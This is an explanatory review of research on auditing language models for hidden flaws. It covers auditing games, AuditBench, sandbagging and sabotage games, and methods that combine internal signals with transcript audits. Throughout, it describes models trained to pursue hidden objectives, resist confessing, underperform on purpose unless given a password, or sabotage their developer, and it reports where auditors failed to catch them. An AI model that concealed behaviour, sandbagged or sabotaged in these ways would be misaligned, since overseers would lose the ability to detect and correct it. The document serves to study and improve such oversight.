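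Four teams of people investigated the original model. Three found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later and much larger test of auditing tools. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that success in earlier work on this task depended crucially on access to the training data, where a search can turn up the invented documents. An outside auditor may well lack that access.

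Some black-box methods also produced clues. When auditors had the original target write the user's next message, 1.2% of the samples revealed something about reward-model bias. When they had it continue a text that described "the assistant" in the third person, 11.4% did. Even the lower rate could be useful to an auditor who draws a thousand samples. In the replication, both rates fell almost to zero once the model had learned to resist questioning, so the usefulness of these methods depends heavily on how the target was trained.

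### Automated investigators

People can't play the same game again once they know the answer, and four results are too few to compare tools. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore replaced the teams with an investigator agent, a language model that can question the target, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent solved the game in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. Both rates may be lower on an unfamiliar target, because Anthropic used this game while developing the agent.

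A second kind of agent from the same project holds hundreds of conversations with a model at once and looks for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to review the many transcripts it flagged. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic researchers released later in 2025, also expands short instructions into conversations of several turns, then scores the transcripts for concerning or bizarre behaviour.

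Interpretability tools and data search helped most in solving the game. However, the sparse autoencoder (SAE) helped only if its training data included the invented documents. Agents using an SAE trained on other text failed.

The likely reason is that dictionaries tend to miss rare concepts, and little ordinary text discusses a shared set of reward-model biases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also worry that an SAE trained on the documents may mainly be an elaborate way to search them. In a real audit, nobody would know which documents to include.

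The replication is somewhat encouraging. Its SAE came from the original Llama model and had never processed the invented documents, yet one of its latents was active both on those documents and when the new target exploited various biases, such as quoting a country's population for no reason or recommending a film. But in the original Llama, this latent responds mostly to technical text, including chemistry, so its label would give an auditor little hint of the answer. The researchers already knew what they were looking for and are unsure whether the latent would have helped a team that didn't.

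### AuditBench

AuditBench extends the test to 56 targets. All the main targets started as Llama 3.3 70B and play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, show up in ordinary conversation. Others need a particular context, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

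Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. Transcript training used 3,000 conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Document training used 40,000 texts about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

The models then confessed too readily to be realistic targets. Sheshadri and colleagues found that document-trained models admitted their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts and transcript-trained ones on about 9%. They therefore trained the models to resist confessing. In the milder version, the models imitated conversations from which another model had removed the confessions. The stronger version, which uses a method called KTO, also penalised the original confessions and reduced the rate to 1 or 2%. Each behaviour appears in all four combinations of training data and resistance training, which gives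 the 56 models.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target and set the target's system prompt. In 12 of the 13 tool configurations, it had one more tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it named ten possible hidden behaviours, and the run counted as a success if another model judged any of them correct. There were 16 runs for each combination of target and configuration, more than 11,000 in all.

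| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, automated | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, automated | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the target's reply, automated | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, operated by the agent itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the automated versions, a second language model writes many varied prompts, runs them all on the target and gives the agent the results. The gains came mostly from the document-trained models. Continuing plain text worked especially well on them, with success rates of 86.6% after the milder training against confession and 82.6% after the stronger. This makes sense, because a model trained on documents about itself is likely to write more of them when it continues plain text.

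Results with Petri varied widely around the average, depending on the behaviour. Agents with its transcripts identified models that defer to users even when the users are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents that could only chat. For models that withhold information to protect animals, agents with the transcripts succeeded in 37 runs and chat-only agents in 60. Petri's standard instructions mostly set up opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, which few of the planted behaviours involve.

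The five white-box tools were the logit lens, an SAE, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. On average, they helped with only one of the four types of target:

| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | White-box tools compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | 46.9% against 40.2% |
| Transcripts | Milder | About equal, near 34% |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points worse |
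| Transcripts | Stronger | 3.8 points worse |

The document-trained models with milder training were also the easiest to audit overall. On the hardest models, those given transcript training with KTO, no tool raised success by more than 2.1 points.

The clearest case for SAEs comes from a document-trained model with the milder training, which expresses doubts about regulation whenever a conversation turns to specific AI laws. Agents that could only chat with the model identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, while agents with the SAE did so in 8. SAE latents related to AI governance and criticism of government led the agents to ask about AI policy until the bias became apparent.

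If the SAE made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance in fewer than one in a hundred comparisons on a given model. But the researchers picked this case from 56 models, and SAEs gave little benefit on average for any type of target. The relevance of the latents is better evidence than the number of successes that the SAE helped here. Other tools did even better on the same model, with 14 successes for activation oracles and 15 each for two of the automated black-box tools.

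A single behaviour can also account for much of a tool's average. There are only 14 models of each type, so the oracles' improvement from 1 to 14 successes on this behaviour adds almost 6 points to their average for the type. The researchers had developed the tools on 12 of the 56 models, all with the milder training, including some with the behaviour about regulation. Tuning the tools on similar cases may therefore explain part of the gain from 40.2% to 46.9%.

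### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator agent, by having a language model judge whether a tool's output contained enough information to identify the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the agent's results, a problem they call the tool-to-agent gap. The judge only has to recognise a known behaviour in the output, but the agent has to decide to use the tool, notice the useful part and think of the right explanation.

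Agents never tried plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. The automated version reliably revealed behaviours that agents found in only about 15% of runs. When agents could write the start of the target's reply, they often chose words the target would probably have written anyway.

Noisy tools also distracted the agents. Steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it didn't have, and the agents then investigated those. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and in half of those runs they used the questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. On the easiest type of target, Petri lowered success by 5 points and honesty steering lowered it by 11, even though the agents were free to ignore both tools.

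In other runs, the agent had the evidence but didn't work out what it meant. One model writes code that passes particular tests without solving the problem. The SAE listed a directly relevant latent, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but agents responded with general questions about puzzles and coding. Agents also misread evidence that wasn't internal. Petri's summaries of another model plainly described its growing enthusiasm over a conversation, and agents mistook this for sycophancy.

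Automating the black-box tools mainly solved the problem of agents not using them. The logit lens, the SAE and the oracles already ran on a fixed set of 50 general prompts, but their raw output was too long and noisy for an agent to use directly. The SAE and oracle outputs had needed several stages of filtering. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents become more capable.

### Finding a cause without the training data

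Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the 2025 target again to test natural language autoencoders (NLAs). They trained both an NLA and an SAE without the invented documents, but they initialised the NLA from the target's weights, which already encoded some of what the documents said.

The investigator was Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it didn't know about the original game. It had to identify the root cause of the misbehaviour and as many of the resulting habits as it could. In a typical success, the investigator got the audited model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA over the answer, and found descriptions of the habit as a known reward-model bias.

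Without training data, agents with the NLA identified the root cause in 12% of runs, according to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*. Agents that could only talk to the target or use the SAE almost never found it. At that 12% rate, ten independent runs would include at least one success about 72% of the time, but an auditor would still have to recognise the right report among the wrong ones.

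With access to all the training data, NLAs also raised the success rate, while SAEs did not. NLAs made no difference when the agent could search only the pretraining text, which contained the invented documents. The agent could find them almost immediately with a query such as "reward model". Agents restricted to this text did better than agents with all the data, because agents with all the data mostly searched the later stages of training, where they expected to find the cause.

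Agents with the NLA didn't find significantly more of the model's habits. The NLA mainly helped them trace habits they had already noticed to their causes. AuditBench doesn't measure this benefit, because its agents only have to name the behaviour.

The choice of layer favoured the NLA. The researchers took activations from just before the middle of the network because earlier work had found a latent for reward-model bias there. An auditor with a new model wouldn't know which layer to examine, and NLAs for a later layer didn't reveal the cause.

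The researchers also changed the grading rule from the earlier experiments, adding a clause to count internal evidence because the old rule gave too little credit to reports that relied on it. Two of them graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the instructions until the automatic grader agreed with them, then kept the rule fixed for every run. The change is reasonable, since a rule that only credits evidence from training data would defeat the purpose of the test. However, the win rate now depends on accepting the model's internal labels as evidence, and an NLA can invent them. The grader's agreement on the 22 reports is also weak evidence of its reliability, because the researchers tuned it on those reports.

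### Games that include innocent models

Every AuditBench model has something for an auditor to find, so the benchmark can't measure how often a tool flags a harmless model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game, organised mainly by the UK AI Security Institute, that included harmless models. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming, which could make a dangerous model appear safe in tests.

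A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two underperformed unless the prompt contained a hidden "password", which let the red team prove that the models still had the ability. Cedar imitated the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B on many kinds of task, while Oak did so only on hacking challenges. The three harmless models included one that overused double negatives and one that sometimes switched languages, both meant to attract false accusations. Oak also overused double negatives, so auditors couldn't use this habit to tell which models were harmless.

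A blue team of similar size then had 160 person-hours to investigate with transcripts, prompting and probes for deception. It classified one of the five models correctly, while guessing would get two or three right on average. It accused all three harmless models and recommended deploying only Cedar, which was not one of them. Its one correct answer, that Oak was sandbagging, was partly luck, because the team was more confident about general reasoning tasks, where Oak was performing normally, than about the hacking challenges, where it was sandbagging.

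The deception probes correctly indicated that Cedar was sandbagging on many tasks, and relying on them would have improved the team's predictions somewhat. But the team gave the probes little weight because they also responded to double negatives and had been hard to calibrate and validate. This was an example of what AuditBench calls a tool-to-agent gap, except that the agents here were human auditors.

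The blue team then had another 80 person-hours, this time with permission to train the models. Training on one correct answer from a test restored Cedar's full performance, and the team raised its estimate that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. It also cleared one harmless model but wrongly changed its mind about Oak, which left it with two correct answers out of five. It hadn't had time to train Oak on a hacking challenge, which later analysis suggested would probably have exposed it.

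Training on a correct answer from the right kind of test removed the sandbagging in every case, but it sometimes improved harmless models as well. An improvement therefore doesn't prove that a model was hiding its abilities. Developers can use the method to measure a model's abilities accurately without knowing why its score was low, but auditors can't rely on it in the same way to decide whether the model was sandbagging.

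After the game, the teams tried further methods. A shorter account, also titled *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, reports that probes trained on examples of sandbagging would have caught Cedar on some tasks but missed Oak. SAE latents for errors, hedging and refusal were more active in the sandbagging models, though the search was brief. The researchers already knew which models were sandbagging, so the results don't show that the blue team would have won with the same tools.

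### Why the results differ

How much internal access helps depends largely on what the auditor is trying to find. A planted behaviour has to appear somewhere in the model's outputs, so an auditor can find it with a black-box tool by trying enough varied prompts, but the cause of a behaviour may never appear there. This is probably why black-box tools did better in AuditBench while an internal tool did better in the NLA experiment, although the two also used different investigators and targets.

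An auditor's success also depends on what it knows beforehand. In the earlier tests of models with secret words, the auditor already knew there was a word to find. AuditBench's agents knew only that something was wrong with the model, and many of their failures came from not thinking of the right hypothesis. In Minder and colleagues' experiment, where internal access helped much more, the agents could compare the target with the model from before fine-tuning. None of AuditBench's white-box tools makes that comparison, so the benchmark's results provide little evidence about audits by a developer who has kept the earlier version.

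Whether white-box tools look useful can also depend on the baseline. On AuditBench's easiest targets, they improve on plain chat by 6.7 points but look poor compared with automated text continuation, which reaches 86.6%. An auditor with internal access can use black-box tools too, so it is more useful to know whether adding internal tools to the best black-box ones helps. AuditBench gave its agents only one extra tool at a time, so its results don't show this.

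### Planted flaws and natural ones

Natural faults may be harder to find than planted ones. AuditBench's models come from narrow fine-tuning, which can leave unusually clear traces in the activations, while a fault that emerges from broad training may be more diffuse. Results also differ widely between AuditBench's four types of target, which shows that they can depend heavily on how researchers planted the flaw. Nobody knows which type, if any, best resembles a future commercial model. The original model can also have faults of its own, so an agent that reports a real problem may still fail the test because that problem isn't the planted one.

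In other respects, planted flaws may be harder to find. The developers of Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't trained it to hide its habit of answering in Russian, whereas AuditBench's models were also trained not to confess. Taylor and colleagues point out that their sandbagging models had learned to underperform directly, without reasoning about it in writing, so an auditor had no plan to read. A model that sandbagged to pursue its own goal might reveal more, but it might also adapt to resist the auditor's methods, including the training that worked so well on Cedar.

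The investigators will probably improve too. AuditBench used a small model as its investigator, and a stronger one might make better use of the same internal evidence. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and didn't accuse either of two harmless ones. The sabotaging models weren't trained to hide their behaviour, so in that respect they were easier to catch than AuditBench's models.

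## Ways of combining internal signals with semantic audits

Suppose auditors read several thousand conversations and find that a model accepts a false claim more readily when the user mentions being a professor. They conclude that the model flatters experts. A white-box method run on the same model finds a direction in layer 20 that is unusually active at one token. The direction may explain the flattery or be unrelated to it, and researchers have no standard way to find out.

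### Four obstacles

A semantic audit can describe a whole conversation, while a probe gives a score for each token. A conversation can contain a fault that no single token contains. In one conversation from OpenAI's audit of real usage, the assistant ended eight replies in a row by offering to do the obvious next step instead of doing it. Each offer was harmless, and only the repetition annoyed the user. To get a result for the whole conversation from a probe, someone has to decide how to combine thousands of scores. Averaging them can hide a brief signal, while taking the maximum lets one bad reading flag the whole conversation.

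Internal signals and semantic audits also have different vocabularies. "Flatters experts" is a useful category for people, but the model may have no single direction for it. The labels on sparse autoencoder latents don't always help match the two. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) used 75 latents to predict when a model refuses a request. Among the ten with the most weight, one was labelled "No coherent semantic theme" and another "Weak surface-form template detector".

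People can judge how a model behaved, such as whether a reply was flattering, but they have no ground truth for why it behaved that way. When researchers deliberately train a flaw into a model, they know what they trained it to do, but not necessarily which mechanism the training produced.

Finally, one language model often describes the activations or labels the latents, while another grades the outputs. If both models mistake ordinary politeness for flattery, their results will agree but be wrong.

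### OpenAI's audit of users' reactions

OpenAI's audit, which Sheahan describes, uses only the text of conversations, from users whose settings allow it. It works roughly like this:

1. A reasoning model looks for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse.
2. It considers whether something ChatGPT did wrong could explain the change.
3. It describes the problem, quotes the evidence, and rates the severity from 0 to 7.
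4. Models group similar problems and summarise each group.

One user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete data under certain conditions, which could have meant deleting certain cells or entire rows. ChatGPT assumed rows without asking and included no backup, and the user reported losing all their data. Someone who read only the code would probably have missed this fault, because it depended on what the user meant.

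The change in mood is a fairly weak signal. Conversations that deteriorate are about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's published rules for its models. At that rate, if one conversation in ten deteriorated, those conversations would contain only about 18% of all violations. Flattery may even make deterioration less likely, since flattered users are often pleased.

OpenAI tested the reasoning models on a separate set of conversations with severity labels from human experts. GPT-5 did better than the older o3, which did better than o1. The human labels were important because GPT-5 had written some of the replies in the test. On real traffic, the method reproduced known differences between models, such as GPT-5 being less colloquial than GPT-4o. This check is sensible but only covers differences people had already noticed.

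Internal evidence could help investigators choose which conversations to read. A probe or an anomaly score could add conversations in which the user stayed happy. Internal evidence could also help with diagnosis, because running a saved conversation through the same version of the model recovers its activations. In the macro case, an investigator could look for signs that the model had represented both meanings of the request. If it had, training it to ask clarifying questions might help. If it had represented only one, it would first need to get better at recognising ambiguity.

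Auditors could also use activations to divide a group of similar problems by cause. For example, a group of overconfident replies might include some that the model internally represented as false and others that were honest mistakes.

### One side proposes and the other tests

The simplest way to combine internal signals with semantic audits is to use one to suggest an explanation and the other to test it. Anthropic did this when decoded activations led it to search for the training data behind Claude Opus 4.6's Russian replies. An investigator can also start from an unusual activation and then write prompts to test whether it corresponds to a behaviour. Either way, the test should use new evidence. An investigator who suspects flattery after reading twenty transcripts can't use those same transcripts to confirm it.

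Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, automated part of this process. Their agent, which runs on GPT-4o mini, receives an activation $a$ but not the text that produced it. It searches a database of 26 million activations, each stored with its surrounding text, and reads the texts whose activations are most similar to $a$. If many are about music, for example, it averages their activations to get a direction $u$ of length 1, and removes that direction from the original:

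$$a' = a - (u^{\top}a)\,u$$

It then searches again with $a'$. If the music texts no longer appear, the agent accepts the theme and looks for the next one.

They compared the agent with an activation oracle and a sparse autoencoder on versions of Gemma 2 9B:

| Test | Retrieval agent | Activation oracle | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a named concept (AUROC) | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.704 |
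| The same, against closely related texts only (AUROC) | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.693 |
| Naming a secret word, or a closely related one | 73% | 80% | 51% |
| Identifying the gender a model assumes | 94% | 91% | 72% |

The abstract lists secret elicitation among the agent's wins, but the oracle did better on secret words. The agent came close with a single search and no training, which suggests that much of what the oracle reports about these models can also be found by looking up similar text.

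The agent's check doesn't show that a theme affected the model's answer. Showing that would still take ablation or steering. The results also depend on what is in the database. The agent did poorly on summaries of US congressional bills until Balasubramanian and Feizi added some legal documents to it. An auditor could instead add conversations that people have already judged, so that each search result comes with a verdict. However, the search might match conversations by topic rather than by fault.

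Dividing the work this way doesn't help if nobody thinks of the right explanation, a failure that accounts for part of the tool-to-agent gap.

### Written descriptions as a common format

An auditor can compare the descriptions from activation oracles and natural language autoencoders (NLAs) directly with the transcript. In the flattery case, the auditor could check whether the descriptions mention the user's status just before the model gives in. This method suits long, open-ended conversations because the auditor doesn't have to define a variable or list the possible answers beforehand. The best evidence that it helps is the auditing game in the previous section, where NLAs let some agents find a root cause without the training data.

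Besides inventing details, these methods can react to the topic of a text instead of the property the auditor cares about. The second row of the table shows the results of a test for this. For the concept of JSON, a common data format, the closely related texts included code that handles data but never mentions JSON. When the only texts to reject were closely related ones like these, the oracle's AUROC fell by 0.121, compared with 0.036 for the retrieval agent. In an audit, the equivalent mistake would be to report deference in every conversation that involves a professor.

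When Balasubramanian and Feizi asked the oracle for five distinct concepts in a passage, 24% of its answers on one dataset and 31% on another were near-duplicates of earlier ones. An auditor who counted each answer separately would overestimate the evidence.

Shared errors are a particular danger with this approach, because a model that has read the audit's conclusion can easily find support for it in a vague description of the activations. It is safer to have one model describe the activations without seeing the audit, have another judge the transcript without seeing the descriptions, and compare their outputs only after both have finished.

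### Matching a concept to internal states

Causal abstraction is a much stricter way to connect the two levels. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers can already account for everything a network does in terms of its weights and activations, but they lack an explanation that is both faithful to these low-level causal facts and understandable to people. The theory treats the explanation as a small algorithm with named variables. The algorithm is faithful if changing one of its variables has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

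Researchers test this with interchange interventions. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) uses a multiple-choice question about the colour of coconuts, with options labelled X, C, P and A. Brown is the second option, so the right answer is C. In another question, with options labelled K, B, Q and D, the fourth option is right, so the answer is D.

The hypothesis is that the model first finds the position of the right option and then looks up its label. To test it, the investigator copies the part of the activation that supposedly holds the position from the second question (the source) into the first (the base):

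$$h_{\text{new}} = \pi h_{\text{source}} + (I - \pi)\,h_{\text{base}}$$

Here $\pi$ keeps only the directions being tested. If the hypothesis is right, the model should now answer A, the fourth label in the coconut question. If it answers D, the copied part probably holds the label itself. If it still answers C, the model probably doesn't depend on that part for the position. Ordinary patching measures whether the answer moves towards the other run's answer, while this test requires a specific answer that may not have been right for either prompt.

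According to *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), an algorithm is strictly an abstraction of a network only if the two agree for every input and every intervention. In practice, researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of tested cases in which the algorithm and network agree. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applied the test to BERT, an older language model.

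In the flattery case, the variable could be whether the user is an expert. Copying its value from a professor's conversation into a student's should make the model accept the student's false claims, but should change nothing when the student is right.

Tests of this kind usually need an algorithm that gives the correct answer after each swap, which is a problem for faults, where the model's answer is wrong. Muratore and Mathis take the expected answers from the model itself, so they need only a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them. On science questions, they looked at 111 swaps in which Gemma 2 2B had answered the source question wrongly. Directions trained on the model's own answers carried the wrong choice over in 85.9% of them, compared with 72.1% for directions trained on the correct answers. The method works for small, explicit sets of answers, and they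 expect more abstract variables to be harder.

Middling accuracy can mean that the hypothesis is right for some inputs and wrong for others. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) look for groups of inputs in which nearly every pair passes the test in both directions. In one task, a model had to find a person in a list of ten short statements, and the hypothesis was that it tracks the statement's position. The hypothesis held for the first three statements and the last, but not for those in between. Similarly, an auditor might find that a model defers to doctors but not to lawyers.

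Their result for directions that represent the language spoken in a city is less convincing. Accuracy was only 14.3% overall, but about 98% for swaps among English-speaking cities or among Spanish-speaking cities. Those swaps shouldn't change the language, so a swap that did nothing would also pass.

Causal abstraction also fails as a test if the investigator can use any function to match the network to the algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that any network then matches any algorithm, under fairly weak assumptions. They matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for the task with two names with 100% accuracy, even though these models can't do the task. Most researchers therefore allow only linear functions, although some concepts may not have a linear representation. Repeating the search for a match on an untrained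 copy of the model is a useful control.

### From a concept to the training data

Researchers can also use a direction to trace a behaviour to the training examples that encouraged it. The influence formula in the first section estimates how a training example affects a number $f$ that the model computes. Researchers often choose the model's error on one answer as $f$, but the formula then tends to find examples that share words with that answer. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) instead uses $f = v^{\top}a$, the activation along a direction $v$ that represents the behaviour.

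In one case, a model fine-tuned on misaligned opinions answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon, with some stray remarks about privacy and speech laws. The standard influence formula ranked training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food highest. When the ranking used a direction for "evil" instead, the top themes included slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

To test the rankings, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad, then removed the highest-scoring examples and trained again. A language-model judge rated the retrained model less "evil", and Concept Influence worked better than the standard formula on all four datasets. Training only on the highest-scoring 10 to 20% of examples could make the model worse than training on everything.

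The full calculation took 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples. A shortcut that only measures how far each example's activation points along $v$ took 57 seconds. It often worked about as well, but sometimes failed completely on a dataset of maths solutions with mistakes, where the examples don't look evil. From a set of real conversations with volunteers, the shortcut selected the safest 5%. A model trained on that 5% followed instructions as well as one trained on the full set, and its evil score was 0.8, compared with about 2.3 for the other model. Both scores are very low on a scale of 0 to 100.

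Symbolic mechanistic data attribution fits a simple formula that predicts refusal from the 75 latents. It then trains the model on one example for a single step and estimates how the formula's weights would change. Training on a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog had the intended effect on a latent for violent scenes. It also linked a latent for descriptions of religious and ethnic groups more strongly to refusal, and one for copyright requests to compliance.

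The formula is not very accurate. It correctly predicted refusals for 67.3% of one set of harmful prompts, while always predicting the more common outcome would have scored 62.6%. Habibi and colleagues then used the method to find unsuitable examples in a training set of 200 and retrained the model without them. Accuracy on 200 test prompts rose from 79.5% to 84.0% (nine more prompts) when people reviewed the suggestions, but only to 80.0% (one more prompt) when software chose what to remove. The original model scored 85.0% before any of this training. The study used one random seed and didn't test removing the same number of examples at random, so the method's contribution is unclear.

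Influence calculations are also hard to scale. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instead retrieves training passages whose representations resemble that of an output, and calls this a proxy for influence rather than a causal account. A developer could use any of these methods to shortlist training examples, but only retraining shows whether those examples caused the fault.

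### How much two signals should change an auditor's mind

Evidence from the two sides can be combined with Bayes' rule. Take an invented case in which 5% of models have a certain hidden flaw. An internal flag detects 60% of the flawed models and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, 50 have the flaw and 30 of these get a flag, along with 95 of the 950 sound ones. The probability that a flagged model has the flaw is therefore

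$$\frac{30}{30 + 95} = 24\%$$

The auditor then runs a behavioural test that 50% of flawed models and 10% of sound ones fail. A failure is five times as likely for a flawed model, so the likelihood ratio is 5. If the test's errors have nothing to do with the flag's, 15 of the 30 flawed models fail and so do 9.5 of the 95 sound ones, on average:

$$\frac{15}{15 + 9.5} = 61\%$$

This is too high if the two signals share errors. Suppose that a language model interprets the activations, a similar one grades the test, and both mistake politeness for flattery. The sound models with a flag are then the ones most likely to fail the test as well. If 30% of them fail instead of 10%, the probability is

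$$\frac{15}{15 + 28.5} = 34\%$$

The test could still have a false-alarm rate of 10% over all sound models, so its published error rate would not reveal the problem. In general, the second likelihood ratio has to come from cases that already have a flag:

$$\frac{P(\text{flaw} \mid A, B)}{P(\text{no flaw} \mid A, B)} = \frac{P(\text{flaw})}{P(\text{no flaw})} \times \frac{P(A \mid \text{flaw})}{P(A \mid \text{no flaw})} \times \frac{P(B \mid A, \text{flaw})}{P(B \mid A, \text{no flaw})}$$

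where $A$ is the flag and $B$ is the failed test. If the test only repeats the flag, the last ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 24%. A test that doesn't need a language model as grader is less likely to share the flag's errors. For flattery, software could count how often the model changes a numerical answer when the user claims to be a professor.

### An experiment to measure the benefit

To find out what combining internal signals with semantic audits adds, researchers would need models that behave alike for different reasons. They could train one model on documents claiming that professors are never wrong, and reward another for agreeing with professors even on claims it had earlier called false. Both would defer to professors, but they might need different fixes. The experiment should also include models with only harmless quirks, to measure false positives, and plenty of ordinary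 training data, so that the flaws don't leave unrealistically clear traces.

Investigator agents would audit each model under four conditions, with the same limits on time and computing:

| Condition | Tools for testing outputs | Internal evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | The best available | None |
| Internals only | Ordinary chat | From the model under audit |
| Both | The best available | From the model under audit |
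| Decoy | The best available | From a different model |

The difference between "both" and the better of the first two conditions measures the benefit of combining them. The decoy shows whether the agents benefit from the content of the internal evidence or just from having more material to prompt ideas. If the agents do worse with the decoy than with outputs alone, the irrelevant evidence is misleading them.

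Before learning the answer, each agent would give a probability for every possible flaw and cause, and predict the model's behaviour on new prompts. The organisers could score the probabilities by their squared distance from the truth, which penalises overconfidence. The predictions of behaviour matter because the organisers know how they trained each model but not exactly what it learned. Recording each signal's errors separately on the sound models would also provide the last ratio in the formula above.

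Such an experiment would need many models, because repeated audits of the same model aren't independent evidence about new ones. If combining the evidence raised the success rate from 40% to 55%, and each model appeared in only one condition, the organisers would need about 170 models per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Having fresh agents audit every model in each of the four conditions would probably reduce that number considerably.
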